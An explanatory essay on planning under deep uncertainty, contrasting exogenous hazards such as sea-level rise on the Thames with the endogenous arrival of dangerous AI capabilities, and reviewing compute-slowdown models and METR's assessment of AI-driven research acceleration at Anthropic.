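# Planning under deep uncertainty when decisions shape the arrival of dangerous AI capabilities

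## What is planning under deep uncertainty, and where does it place the hazard?

Planning under deep uncertainty is a branch of policy analysis. It deals with decisions that people must make long before they can know the conditions that will determine whether they chose well, or even agree on how likely those conditions are. A city building a flood barrier, for instance, must choose the barrier's height decades before anyone knows how far the sea will rise. Analysts have developed the field's methods since the 1990s, largely for water supply, flood protection and climate policy.

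Governments and companies that work on artificial intelligence (AI) face this kind of decision. They expect AI systems to gain dangerous capabilities, meaning ones that could cause severe harm, such as giving expert help with weapons or fully automating AI research, but they do not know when. The arrival date depends on how much developers invest, how their rivals react and what policies governments adopt, whereas the sea rises at the same pace whatever height London chooses for its walls. Some of the parties now planning for a dangerous capability are also helping to produce it.

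### Deep uncertainty and the trouble with one forecast

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) calls uncertainty deep when experts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities of its key quantities or the value of the possible outcomes. The book places deep uncertainty near the top of a scale of uncertainty. Lower on the scale, someone choosing a supermarket queue can work with rough probabilities, and someone who keeps an umbrella in the car can list the futures that matter without assigning them probabilities. Under deep uncertainty, there are a great many such futures, or nobody can list them.

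The timing of advanced AI meets every part of that definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, an American policy research organisation, reviews the forecasts. The experts it covers disagree about the model. Some think larger versions of current systems will be enough to reach general human-level ability, while others think it will take a new kind of system. The probabilities are also disputed. In early 2026, prediction markets and models built on computing trends had central estimates in the 2030s, while some leaders of AI companies expected arrival within one to four years. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Reframing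 a question without changing the definition could move the answers by ten to fifteen years. Values can differ too, since a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may still weigh security against innovation differently.

The traditional way to use a forecast is to settle on the most likely future and pick the plan that does best in it. This works well for some problems, such as garbage collection, but badly for many others, because the planner never learns how the chosen plan would do in any other future. Marchau and colleagues cite the Channel Tunnel as a warning. Most of the passenger forecasts left out competition from low-cost airlines and the price changes ferry operators made in response to the tunnel. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried less traffic than forecast.

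The two omissions differ in kind. Cheap flights would presumably have come whether or not anyone dug the tunnel, but the ferry operators were reacting to the tunnel itself. No amount of data on the outside world would therefore have been enough, because the forecasters also had to work out what others would do once the project went ahead.

Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, calls the quest for predictions "counterproductive and sometimes dangerous" for problems such as climate change. One reason is that opponents of a policy can attack the forecast behind it instead of the policy itself, even when the policy would have held up under quite different forecasts. Sarma and colleagues are less critical of forecasting for AI. They find trends in computing power and investment informative, and would use forecasts to build scenarios but not to optimise a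 plan around any one date.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making tests strategies against many possible futures and looks for those that do acceptably well in most of them. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with analysis that uses models and data to describe a single best-estimate future. Analysts and decisionmakers frame the problem, propose strategies, run each strategy through many simulated futures, find the conditions under which each one fails, and revise the strategies, then repeat the process.

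For the framing step, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes proposed four headings in RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts know the scheme as XLRM, after the letters:

- X, the exogenous uncertainties, are "factors, outside the control of the decisionmakers, which may nonetheless prove important" to whether a strategy succeeds.
- L, the policy levers, are the near-term actions that make up the strategies.
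- R, the relationships, describe how the factors act on one another, and so how the future unfolds for a given choice of levers and a given set of uncertainties. Usually R is a computer model.
- M, the measures, are the standards by which the interested parties rank the results.

The book's example is economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. It lists growth rates and population under X, along with future decisionmakers and their information, values and capabilities, so other people's choices count as part of the outside world. Decoupling rates, the speed at which economies reduce pollution per unit of output, also appear under X, while policies to speed up decoupling appear under L. The two are listed separately because some decoupling would happen anyway and policy can add to it. The cost and effectiveness of policy form a further entry under X, and the equations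 in R combine all of these. XLRM can thus handle a factor that the planner partly controls, provided that the analysts first separate it into its parts.

An early application to climate policy shows the remaining steps. The analysts proposed four strategies for cutting greenhouse gas emissions: a carbon tax, a subsidy for low-carbon technology, both together, and neither. They ran each through 1,611 simulated futures. Every future reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000, but emissions in the middle of the twenty-first century differed among them by up to a factor of ten. The analysts quickly ruled out the subsidy alone and no action, then looked for the conditions that determined which of the other two did better. The tax alone did best where climate damage was small and new technology spread easily among users. The combination did best elsewhere, and was only slightly worse than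 the tax where the tax did best. Finally, they used a search algorithm to look for a future that would overturn this result, varying uncertainties they had not yet explored, and found none. Users of the method accept that this is weaker than a proof, since no search covers every possible future.

To say that a strategy "lost little", analysts need a way to score it, and they often use regret: the gap between a strategy's result in a given future and the best result any strategy could have had in that future. For strategy *s* in future *f*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes define it, in substance, as

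Regret(*s*, *f*) = max over all *s′* of Performance(*s′*, *f*) − Performance(*s*, *f*)

with performance scored on one of the measures in M. Analysts can also divide the result by the best performance available, because falling $100 short matters more when the best strategy earns $200 than when it earns $1,000,000.

Suppose a city is choosing how to build its sea wall. The invented figures below show the net benefit in billions of pounds, with the regret in brackets.

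| Strategy | Slow sea-level rise | Fast sea-level rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build high now | 4 (5) | 7 (0) | 5 |
| Wait | 9 (0) | −5 (12) | 12 |
| Build in stages | 7 (2) | 6 (1) | 2 |

Building in stages is not the best choice in either future, so a planner with a firm forecast would never pick it. It is robust because its regret is small in both. The comparison also assumes that the city's choice does not change the two futures, which is a safe assumption for a sea wall.

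The statistician L. J. Savage proposed picking the strategy with the smallest maximum regret (the last column of the table). Lempert, Popper and Bankes prefer the looser standard of small regret across a wide range of futures and measures. Savage's rule can be too sensitive to improbable disasters, and members of a group can manipulate it by misstating the weight they give to different futures. The first objection deserves some caution for AI, since improbable disasters are a large part of what planners worry about.

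### Adaptive pathways

Staged building did well in the table because the city could see some of the future before committing the rest of its money. An adaptive pathway turns this into a full plan, a sequence of actions in which planners take the later ones when monitored conditions require them. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) gave the approach the form that planners now generally use. It starts from the observation that every measure has a limit. A flood wall of a certain height is adequate only up to some sea level, whether the sea gets there in 2050 or in 2110. Planners can therefore first work out which conditions would make each measure inadequate, then use scenarios to estimate when those conditions would arrive.

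London's defences against the tidal Thames are a standard case. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* describes a programme, begun in 2012, that maintains the existing walls and gates while preparing to upgrade them as the sea rises. Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the condition for raising the defences downstream of the Barrier by 0.3 or 0.6 metres, depending on the place. The condition is met when the water level at Southend-on-Sea with a 0.1 per cent chance of being exceeded in any one year passes 5.24 metres above the national zero point for heights. The Barrier must close more often as the sea rises, and engineers want to keep the average at or below 50 closures a year so that they have time to maintain it. Beyond that limit, the choices include improving the Barrier, adding flood storage, fitting locks that let boats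 through during frequent closures, or building a new barrier elsewhere.

A city that waited for the threshold before ordering a new barrier would spend years unprotected. The plan therefore needs a trigger, a level of the monitored quantity at which the next action must start, and the trigger has to come early enough to cover the lead time, which runs from the trigger firing to the moment the action must be working. If *h* is the level at which the present measure stops being adequate, *t* the trigger level and *r* the speed at which the water rises, the condition is

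(*h* − *t*) / *r* ≥ lead time

With a lead time of 30 years, the trigger must be at least 15 centimetres below the threshold if the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, and 45 centimetres below if it rises 15 millimetres a year. A cautious planner uses the fastest rise that seems plausible and accepts the risk of building too soon. A steadier measurement, such as average sea level, may also give a better warning than extreme floods, which the city fears but which are too rare to reveal a trend in time.

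Lead times are also easy to underestimate. According to *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the option for the end of the century must be working by 2070 on current projections. To leave enough time for planning and approval, the planners have moved the deadline for choosing it from 2050 to 2040, which gives them 30 years instead of 20. They will reassess all the options by 2030, and every option stays open until they decide.

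Lempert, Popper and Bankes note that decisionmakers can also feign adaptivity to put off a hard choice. Still, the logic of the trigger is sound for the Thames, in large part because the Environment Agency's decision to wait for a signal does not make the sea rise faster.

### Exogenous hazards and endogenous arrival

Sea-level rise on the Thames is an exogenous hazard for the people who plan London's defences, because its timing and size do not depend on what they do. National emissions policy has some influence on sea level, but planners cannot change it by building a higher wall at Gravesend. An analyst can therefore keep sea-level rise under X while comparing one wall with another.

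Whether a hazard is exogenous depends on who is planning. Marchau and colleagues list technological development among the external forces that decisionmakers cannot control, but note in a footnote that what counts as external depends on which decisionmakers the analyst has in mind. Their example is European Commission policy, which is an outside force for most planners in Europe but not for the Commission. The same distinction applies to AI. A hospital preparing for an outbreak that someone caused with AI help can no more influence when that capability arrives than London can influence the tides. A government that funds computing centres, or a company that trains the most advanced models, may have considerable influence. For them the arrival is endogenous, meaning that its date depends on the decisions of the planner, of developers or of others reacting to them.

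Advice on AI planning mostly follows the flood model. Sarma and colleagues recommend investments that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, including technical expertise in government and the capacity to evaluate AI systems. They want security measures to be based on what a system can demonstrably do and to apply before it is sold, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. They also propose triggers for reassessing the plan, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or AI doing more than half of AI research. These recommendations would make sense if planners' decisions didn't affect when capabilities arrive.

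The same paper advises the United States government to keep supporting AI research, computing infrastructure and talent whatever it believes about timing. That may be good policy for other reasons, but research money and computing capacity help bring new capabilities sooner. The effect could be small, and its size is an empirical question. In XLRM terms, though, the support is a policy lever (L) that affects the arrival date, which the plan treats as an external uncertainty (X). Sarma and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They ask forecasters to estimate how timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios, because decisionmakers can't tell from a probability alone whether their own actions would change it.

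The mismatch is sharper when the advice is for developers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) relies in part on an "uncertain timelines assumption", which holds that a broad range of arrival dates is plausible, including some before the end of the decade. It concludes that frontier developers need safety measures they can put in place at any time. This is sensible preparation, but it treats the date as something for developers to be uncertain about, even though their own spending and research help determine it.

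Planners had terms for this well before they turned to AI. RAND researchers developed Assumption-Based Planning with the US Army, and robust decision making later absorbed it. It separates shaping actions, which influence which future comes about, from hedging actions, which limit the damage if a bad one does. London can only hedge against the tide, but a government or an AI company can do both, and many of its decisions shape the future unintentionally. For example, a new data centre built to meet expected demand may also bring a dangerous capability closer. When such a planner draws up an XLRM table, the arrival date is listed under X, the external uncertainties, even though it changes with the planner's own choices under L, the policy levers.

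## Is the hazard outside the planner's control in climate adaptation?

For a single city, the hazard is almost entirely outside the planner's control. The sea level at Southend depends on greenhouse gases from every country, and on oceans and ice sheets that take centuries to adjust to them. London produces a small share of those gases, and if it stopped emitting tomorrow, its engineers would still need to plan almost the same flood walls.

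The world as a whole has some control over the hazard, because it chooses its emissions. Marangoni, Lamontagne and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive mitigation strategies hedge against extreme climate futures*, simulated the climate and the world economy together. Median warming peaks at 2.4 °C above pre-industrial temperatures with the deepest emission cuts their model allows, and rises above 6 °C with no climate policy. Sea level follows temperature after a long delay, so people collectively decide much of the rise that each coastal city cannot control.

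*The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) traces how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has tried to serve both kinds of planner. The panel's latest assessment gives coastal planners the range of dates when the sea might reach a given level, which they need for an adaptive pathway. Planning for emissions is harder to support. The experts who wrote the IPCC's emissions scenarios around 2000 refused, despite pressure, to say how likely each one was, partly because people change what they do in response to what they expect. The paper also describes the main uncertainties in cutting emissions as "not just exogenous", since policy can help create cheaper low-carbon technology.

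### The levee effect

London cannot control the tide, but its flood walls may affect how much damage a flood could do. A wall makes floods less frequent on the land behind it, which attracts people and businesses. Residents also take fewer precautions, so the rare flood that gets over the wall does more damage than it would have done before the wall was built. Researchers call this the levee effect or the safe development paradox. The geographer Gilbert White described it in 1942.

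*A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) estimates that new levees raised the rate of residential development by more than 50 per cent compared with areas without levee protection. The effect lasted for decades, though it weakened over time. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) combines a national database of American levees with about 70 years of land-use records. It finds that urban growth sped up more behind new levees than in the surrounding counties. It also finds signs that regulation has gradually reversed this effect, so the effect is not inevitable.

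*The safe development paradox* (Haer, Husby and colleagues, 2020) studies flood damage in the European Union using an agent-based model, in which many simulated decisionmakers act separately and react to one another. Regional governments raise dikes when the benefits exceed the costs. Proactive governments check this every six years, and reactive ones only after a flood. Households decide whether to flood-proof their homes, but they overestimate the danger just after a flood and underestimate it as years pass without one. Population also grows faster behind new dikes, at rates based on Dutch records from 1960 to 2000.

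Proactive protection more than halved the expected damage to homes in 2050, from about €10 billion a year under reactive governments to about €4.5 billion. But a once-in-a-thousand-years flood did 8.6 per cent more damage, on average, under proactive governments, and around London it did €22 million more per square kilometre. A planner who looked only at expected yearly damage would miss this, because such a flood adds only about a thousandth of its damage to that figure.

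Haer and colleagues name weaker household precautions as the main cause of the extra damage. The share of residential areas with flood-proofed or raised buildings was 36 per cent under proactive governments and 39 per cent under reactive ones. But their totals suggest that population growth mattered at least as much in the thousand-year flood. Proactive protection raised the damage by €84 billion, summed over all regions (which would never flood at once), and the increase would have been about €31 billion without the protection's effect on population. Governments could also counteract the problem with financial incentives. If these led households to judge the risk correctly, thousand-year damage was a median of 9 per cent lower than under reactive governments.

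Planners have no ready estimate of how large the levee effect will be in a particular city. In simulations from *Uncertainty in Household Behavior Drives Large Variation* (Bhaduri, Pollack and colleagues, 2025), its size depended mostly on population growth and levee failure under idealised conditions, but more on household behaviour, such as risk aversion, in a realistic coastal setting. Government behaviour matters too. *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments* (Ouazad and Kahn, 2025) finds that policymakers who cannot commit to long-term plans tend to overbuild levees. A plausible explanation is that residents who expect the government to protect whatever they build have less reason to build elsewhere.

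The levee effect changes exposure (the people and property in the flood's path) and vulnerability (how badly a flood would hurt them), but it doesn't make the sea rise faster. River levees can also change the hazard, though mainly for other people. The levees in the Sny Island district on the Mississippi prevent about $51 million of flood damage a year, according to UC Davis, but water that a levee keeps off one floodplain can raise the river elsewhere.

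A planner comparing sea walls can therefore treat the height of the water as fixed, but should let the value of the city behind each wall vary with the wall. The same distinction is useful for AI. A safeguard that leads hospitals and banks to rely more on AI systems increases their exposure, even if it does not affect when a dangerous capability arrives.

### Climate policy as a response to the climate

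Planning can remain adaptive when the planner does influence the hazard, as the work of Marangoni and colleagues shows. They joined DICE, a well-known model of the world economy and climate, to a more detailed model of how the oceans and atmosphere take up heat. Every five years, a strategy sets the share of the world's carbon dioxide emissions to cut. A non-adaptive strategy fixes all the cuts in advance. An adaptive strategy is a rule that sets each cut from recent temperatures. If *a* is the share of emissions cut and *T* is the warming so far, the rule has the form

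*a*(now) = *f*( *T*(one step ago), *T*(one step ago) − *T*(two steps ago) )

A search algorithm looked for versions of *f* that gave the best trade-offs among economic welfare, warming above 2 °C, climate damage and the cost of the cuts.

The rule works because the planner gradually learns from temperature how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide. The rule cuts emissions harder if the world warms quickly and saves money if it warms slowly. For the same expected cost, an adaptive strategy lowered the chance of passing 3 °C by 25 per cent and the chance of passing 4 °C by half. In tests with a more sensitive climate and steeper damage than the strategies were designed for, adapting avoided losses of up to 10 per cent of today's consumption. It gained almost nothing at the extremes, where a strategy cuts emissions as much as possible, or not at all, whatever the temperature.

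This success depends on the planner's actions pushing the hazard in a known direction. Deeper emissions cuts mean less warming, however sensitive the climate is. The success also depends on a single imaginary planner who sets emissions for the whole world and can measure both cuts and temperatures perfectly. Marangoni and colleagues accept that global cuts will probably remain the sum of separate national efforts.

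*Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (Moore, Lacasse and colleagues, 2022) models climate policy without a single planner. Most climate models take policy as an input, but in this one it results from public opinion, political institutions, technology costs and the weather people notice, all linked by eight feedbacks. For instance, people drift towards the opinions of those around them, and new policies can create industries that lobby for more such policies or provoke existing industries to resist. Clean technology gets cheaper as more people install it, but policy has to pay for the first installations, so the process never starts if public support is below a certain level.

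The researchers narrowed the range of possible settings by favouring those that reproduced opinion and carbon prices in nine rich countries from 2013 to 2020, as well as the effect of Sweden's carbon price on its emissions. They then ran 100,000 simulated futures to 2100 and sorted them into five groups.

| Path | Share of runs | Warming by 2091–2100, above 1880–1910 | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
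| Modal path | 48.4% | 2.3 °C | Few unusual settings; emissions peak in the early 2030s |
| Aggressive action | 28.2% | 1.8 °C | Support for policy spreads fast and technology works well |
| Technical challenges | 18.0% | 3.0 °C | Policy much like the modal path's, but technology disappoints |
| Delayed recognition | 3.6% | 3.1 °C | Opinion and institutions change slowly |
| Little and late | 1.8% | 3.6 °C | Divided public and unresponsive institutions |

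The shares are weak as forecasts. They rest on eight years of opinion data, one country's experience with a high carbon price and the assumption that political institutions respond in the same way all century. The model is more convincing on how a warning can fail to produce action. If people compare the weather only with the past eight years, they will notice cold spells even in a warming world, and opponents of climate policy may take these as evidence for their view. A temperature rule assumes that governments will respond to measured warming, which Moore and colleagues treat as one of the things to explain.

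When a model treats policy entirely as an outcome, nobody in it chooses a strategy, so analysts cannot use it directly to compare plans. A planner with limited influence needs an intermediate model, which in XLRM terms puts the planner's own actions under L and everyone else's reactions under R.

### Thresholds that nobody can see

Economists have long studied a simpler version of the problem, in which one manager uses a resource and too much use sets off a catastrophe. Tsur and Zemel (2002), in *Endangered aquifers*, take the case of groundwater near a coast. If *S* is the stock of fresh water, *R*(*S*) the rate at which it naturally refills and *x* the rate of pumping, the stock changes at the rate

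d*S*/d*t* = *R*(*S*) − *x*

Pumping groundwater is worth money, but if the stock falls to some critical level, seawater enters and may ruin the aquifer permanently. A manager who knows the critical level should keep the stock above it. The size of the potential damage doesn't affect the plan, because the damage never happens.

In practice the manager often doesn't know the level. Every further fall is then a gamble, but holding the stock steady is safe, because the aquifer has already survived the present level. Let *F*(*S*) be the probability that the critical level is at or below *S*, and *f*(*S*) the corresponding probability density. The risk from a small further fall, given that nothing has gone wrong so far, is

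*h*(*S*) = *f*(*S*) / *F*(*S*)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the critical level is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 metres on a gauge, so *h*(*S*) is 1/*S* per metre. Lowering the water by another metre is worth £2 million, and seawater intrusion would cost £15 million. A manager who starts at 10 metres should keep pumping until the expected loss from lowering the water another metre, £15/*S* million, reaches £2 million, at 7.5 metres. Someone who takes over the aquifer at 6 metres should hold it there, because going lower is too risky and letting the water recover would sacrifice income without making the aquifer any safer. The best place to stop therefore depends on where the manager began. Tsur and Zemel show more generally that an unknown threshold replaces the single best long-run level with a range of levels, whose size depends on the expected damage.

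The answer changes if the event also depends on chance. Pollution from a nearby source might reach the aquifer at any time, with a probability that depends on how low the water is. No level is then completely safe, even if the aquifer has survived at that level so far. The best plan again brings the water to particular long-run levels, but the risk shifts them. Tsur and Zemel call such events exogenous, which is confusing because the manager still affects their probability.

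Most of this supports caution, but not all of it. Tsur and Zemel's *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity and Ecological Events* cites work by Clarke and Reed (1994) in which the threat of a catastrophe can make it best to use the resource faster, to collect as much as possible before the catastrophe comes. In a later review, Tsur and Zemel (2021) conclude that the right response depends on what triggers the event, what follows it and what form the damage takes.

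Both versions plausibly apply to AI. If danger begins at some fixed but unknown level of capability, existing systems not having caused a catastrophe is evidence that staying at their level is safe. If the danger also depends on chance, such as whether someone with bad intentions gets hold of a system, halting capability growth leaves some of the risk.

### How AI differs

Planners influenced their own hazards before AI, and several of the differences between AI and climate are matters of degree. The most obvious is speed. The temperature rule runs for more than two centuries, with emissions cuts revised every five years. If the shortest AI forecasts are right, the whole transition could happen between two revisions. AI also has only a few leading developers. Large countries already have a noticeable effect on the climate, but one company's decision to train a more powerful model could affect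 when dangerous capabilities arrive more than most governments' decisions affect sea level. Having fewer parties might also make an agreement easier to reach.

Rivalry is harder to match to a climate example. Countries that cut emissions worry that others will benefit without making cuts of their own, but the cuts still reduce warming. An aquifer with several owners is a closer parallel, since one owner can pump the water that another leaves in the ground. Even there, seawater intrusion is an unwanted by-product, as flooding is, and cleaner technology can sometimes provide the benefit without the harm.

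With AI, the dangerous capability may be the product itself. A system that fully automates AI research would be extremely valuable to whoever had it first, so developers have a reason to hurry. No country has a comparable reason to raise sea levels. Visible warming can build support for emission cuts, whereas signs of progress towards a valuable AI capability can attract more investment in it. One developer's restraint could even prompt a racing response, in which a rival increases its own effort. The temperature rule works because the planner can count on restraint to reduce the hazard. An AI planner can count on this only if rivals' reactions are too weak to cancel the effect of the restraint.

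## How far do investment and policy decide when an AI capability arrives?

Before judging how rivals will react to restraint, a planner needs to know how far the restraint would move the arrival date if nobody reacted. That depends on which inputs AI progress requires and how well developers can substitute one for another.

### The inputs to AI progress

Developers can make a more capable AI system by training it with more computing power (compute) or by finding better algorithms and data, which get more out of the same compute. Forecasters often multiply the amount of compute by the gain in efficiency and call the result effective compute. If a company trains a new model with three times the compute of its last one and algorithms that are twice as efficient, effective compute rises sixfold.

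Better algorithms come from research, which needs labour to think of ideas and write the code to test them, and compute to run the experiments. AI systems now do a growing share of this labour.

| Input | How more of it brings a capability closer |
|---|---|
| Training compute | The next model is more capable even if the algorithms stay the same |
| Experiment compute | Researchers can test more ideas, so algorithms improve faster |
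| Human research labour | Researchers produce more ideas, though they need compute to test them |
| AI research automation | AI systems add to the labour, and add more as they improve |

In this simplified picture, a capability arrives when effective compute reaches the level that the capability requires. Investors and governments change the date by changing how fast the inputs grow. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, point out that any policy that slows AI development must either reduce an input or make developers use their inputs less efficiently. For example, a rule that AI systems must reason in text people can read, even where another form works better, would reduce efficiency.

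A large change in one input to AI progress can have a much smaller effect on when a capability arrives. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Faster programming speeds up only part of the research labour, and labour is only one input to better algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI help made engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. It attributes perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of overall progress to algorithms, and the rest to more training compute and spending on data.

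### What happens if compute growth slows

Compute is the input that investors control most directly, because they pay for the chips. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) ask how much later capabilities would arrive if spending on compute grew more slowly. They measure capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that time horizons on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew exponentially.

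Their model has two equations. Let *Y* be the time horizon, *C* the training compute, *A* the efficiency of the algorithms and *E* the experiment compute. The first equation makes the time horizon depend on effective compute:

*Y* ∝ (*A* × *C*)^γ

The second describes research:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides of the second equation by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, the growth of *A* settles at the rate that keeps this fraction constant. Writing *g* for a growth rate, that means

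*g*(*A*) = (λ/β) × *g*(*E*)

If training and experiment compute both grow at the same rate *g*, the time horizon therefore grows at the rate

*g*(*Y*) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g*

The time horizon's growth rate is a constant multiplied by *g*, so halving the growth rate of compute halves it too. A time horizon that doubled every seven months would then double every fourteen. The change isn't immediate, because algorithmic progress takes some months to settle at its new rate.

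The result depends on γ staying the same as models get larger. Whitfill and colleagues checked this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers had used nearly the same algorithms for every size. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, across about four orders of magnitude. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The way the developers trained them probably explains part of this, since adjusting for it improved the fit. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that two families are not much evidence.

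They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute keeps growing at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. In the resulting forecast, models that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If they must succeed 80 per cent of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. The delays are also longer if the levelling off among the largest models is real. In that case, even the ability to complete week-long tasks arrives seven years late instead of two.

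These figures suggest that investment has a very large effect on when a capability arrives, but they rest on data that end in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, so it may be difficult to tell whether the old trend still holds. The forecasts would also be wrong if something other than compute could drive progress.

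### When software can drive progress by itself

The most likely candidate is research labour, which the model leaves out. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiment compute is the only input that limits research. This rules out what they call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems find algorithms that make them better researchers, so progress speeds up without more chips.

In a version of the model where research depends on human labour as well as experiments, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. Labour can't make up for much of the missing compute because companies hire fairly slowly. OpenAI's staff, for instance, has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

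AI labour is different because it can grow with the algorithms. Suppose that compute stays fixed and that AI systems do the research, with their total labour proportional to *A*^φ. If α is the weight of labour in research, the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to

*A*^(αλφ − β)

When αλφ is smaller than β, ideas get harder to find faster than AI researchers improve, and progress slows until someone buys more compute. When αλφ is larger than β, progress accelerates on its own. Whitfill and colleagues use estimates for OpenAI that put α at about 0.67 and λ/β at about 0.95. With those values, φ would have to exceed about 1.6 for progress to accelerate on its own, which means each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would have to roughly triple the amount of useful AI research labour.

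That condition is demanding but not absurd, because better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips and can also make each one more able. The estimates of α and λ/β also describe research done mostly by people, and might not hold once AI systems do most of it. A planner who hopes to delay a capability by limiting chip purchases needs to know whether developers meet the condition.

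### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from inside one company, Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to review internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and to hold about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

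METR's access included benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. METR called this access unprecedented, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. However, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

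The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

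The acceleration is smaller, at 1.4 times, when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would mean some of the apparent acceleration is not real, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

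The cause of the acceleration matters most for the compute model. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, although other factors probably helped to start it in late 2025. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would still be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI.

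Outsiders cannot check that share. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redactions were ["aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers"](). Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the missing parts include METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

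Faster progress can have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, but links it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can produce a burst of progress even if people do all the research. The public evidence is therefore stronger for the acceleration at Anthropic than for its cause. (METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its own early-warning threshold.)

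### The loop from capability to research speed

If METR is right about the cause, Anthropic's progress now speeds up its further progress. A more capable model helps researchers get more done, so they find better algorithms sooner, and those algorithms make the next model more capable still. The strength of this feedback depends on how much of each gain carries through to the next model.

A simple formula shows the losses. If algorithms account for a share *s* of progress, labour has weight *a* in research and AI makes researchers *u* times as productive, then

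overall speed = (1 − *s*) + *s* × *u*^*a*

The first term is the contribution of training compute and data, which AI researchers don't speed up. The exponent *a* is below one because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. With *s* at 0.8 and *a* at 0.5, doubling researchers' productivity makes overall progress only about a third faster.

AI must therefore speed up researchers by much more than two times to double overall progress. Working backwards from METR's estimate, Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens this range to 2 to 3 because it is unclear how much of the speed-up AI caused. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, researchers would have to be 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff have informally reported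 a gain of about 12 times.

In a July note, METR (2026) guesses that overall progress would double when researchers are about 3.5 times as productive, which is a much lower figure. The two estimates may differ mainly in how heavily they weight labour. In the formula above, with *s* at 0.8, researchers must be about 5 times as productive if *a* is one half, but only about 3.4 times if *a* is two thirds. Nobody has measured *a* well for a company where AI does much of the work.

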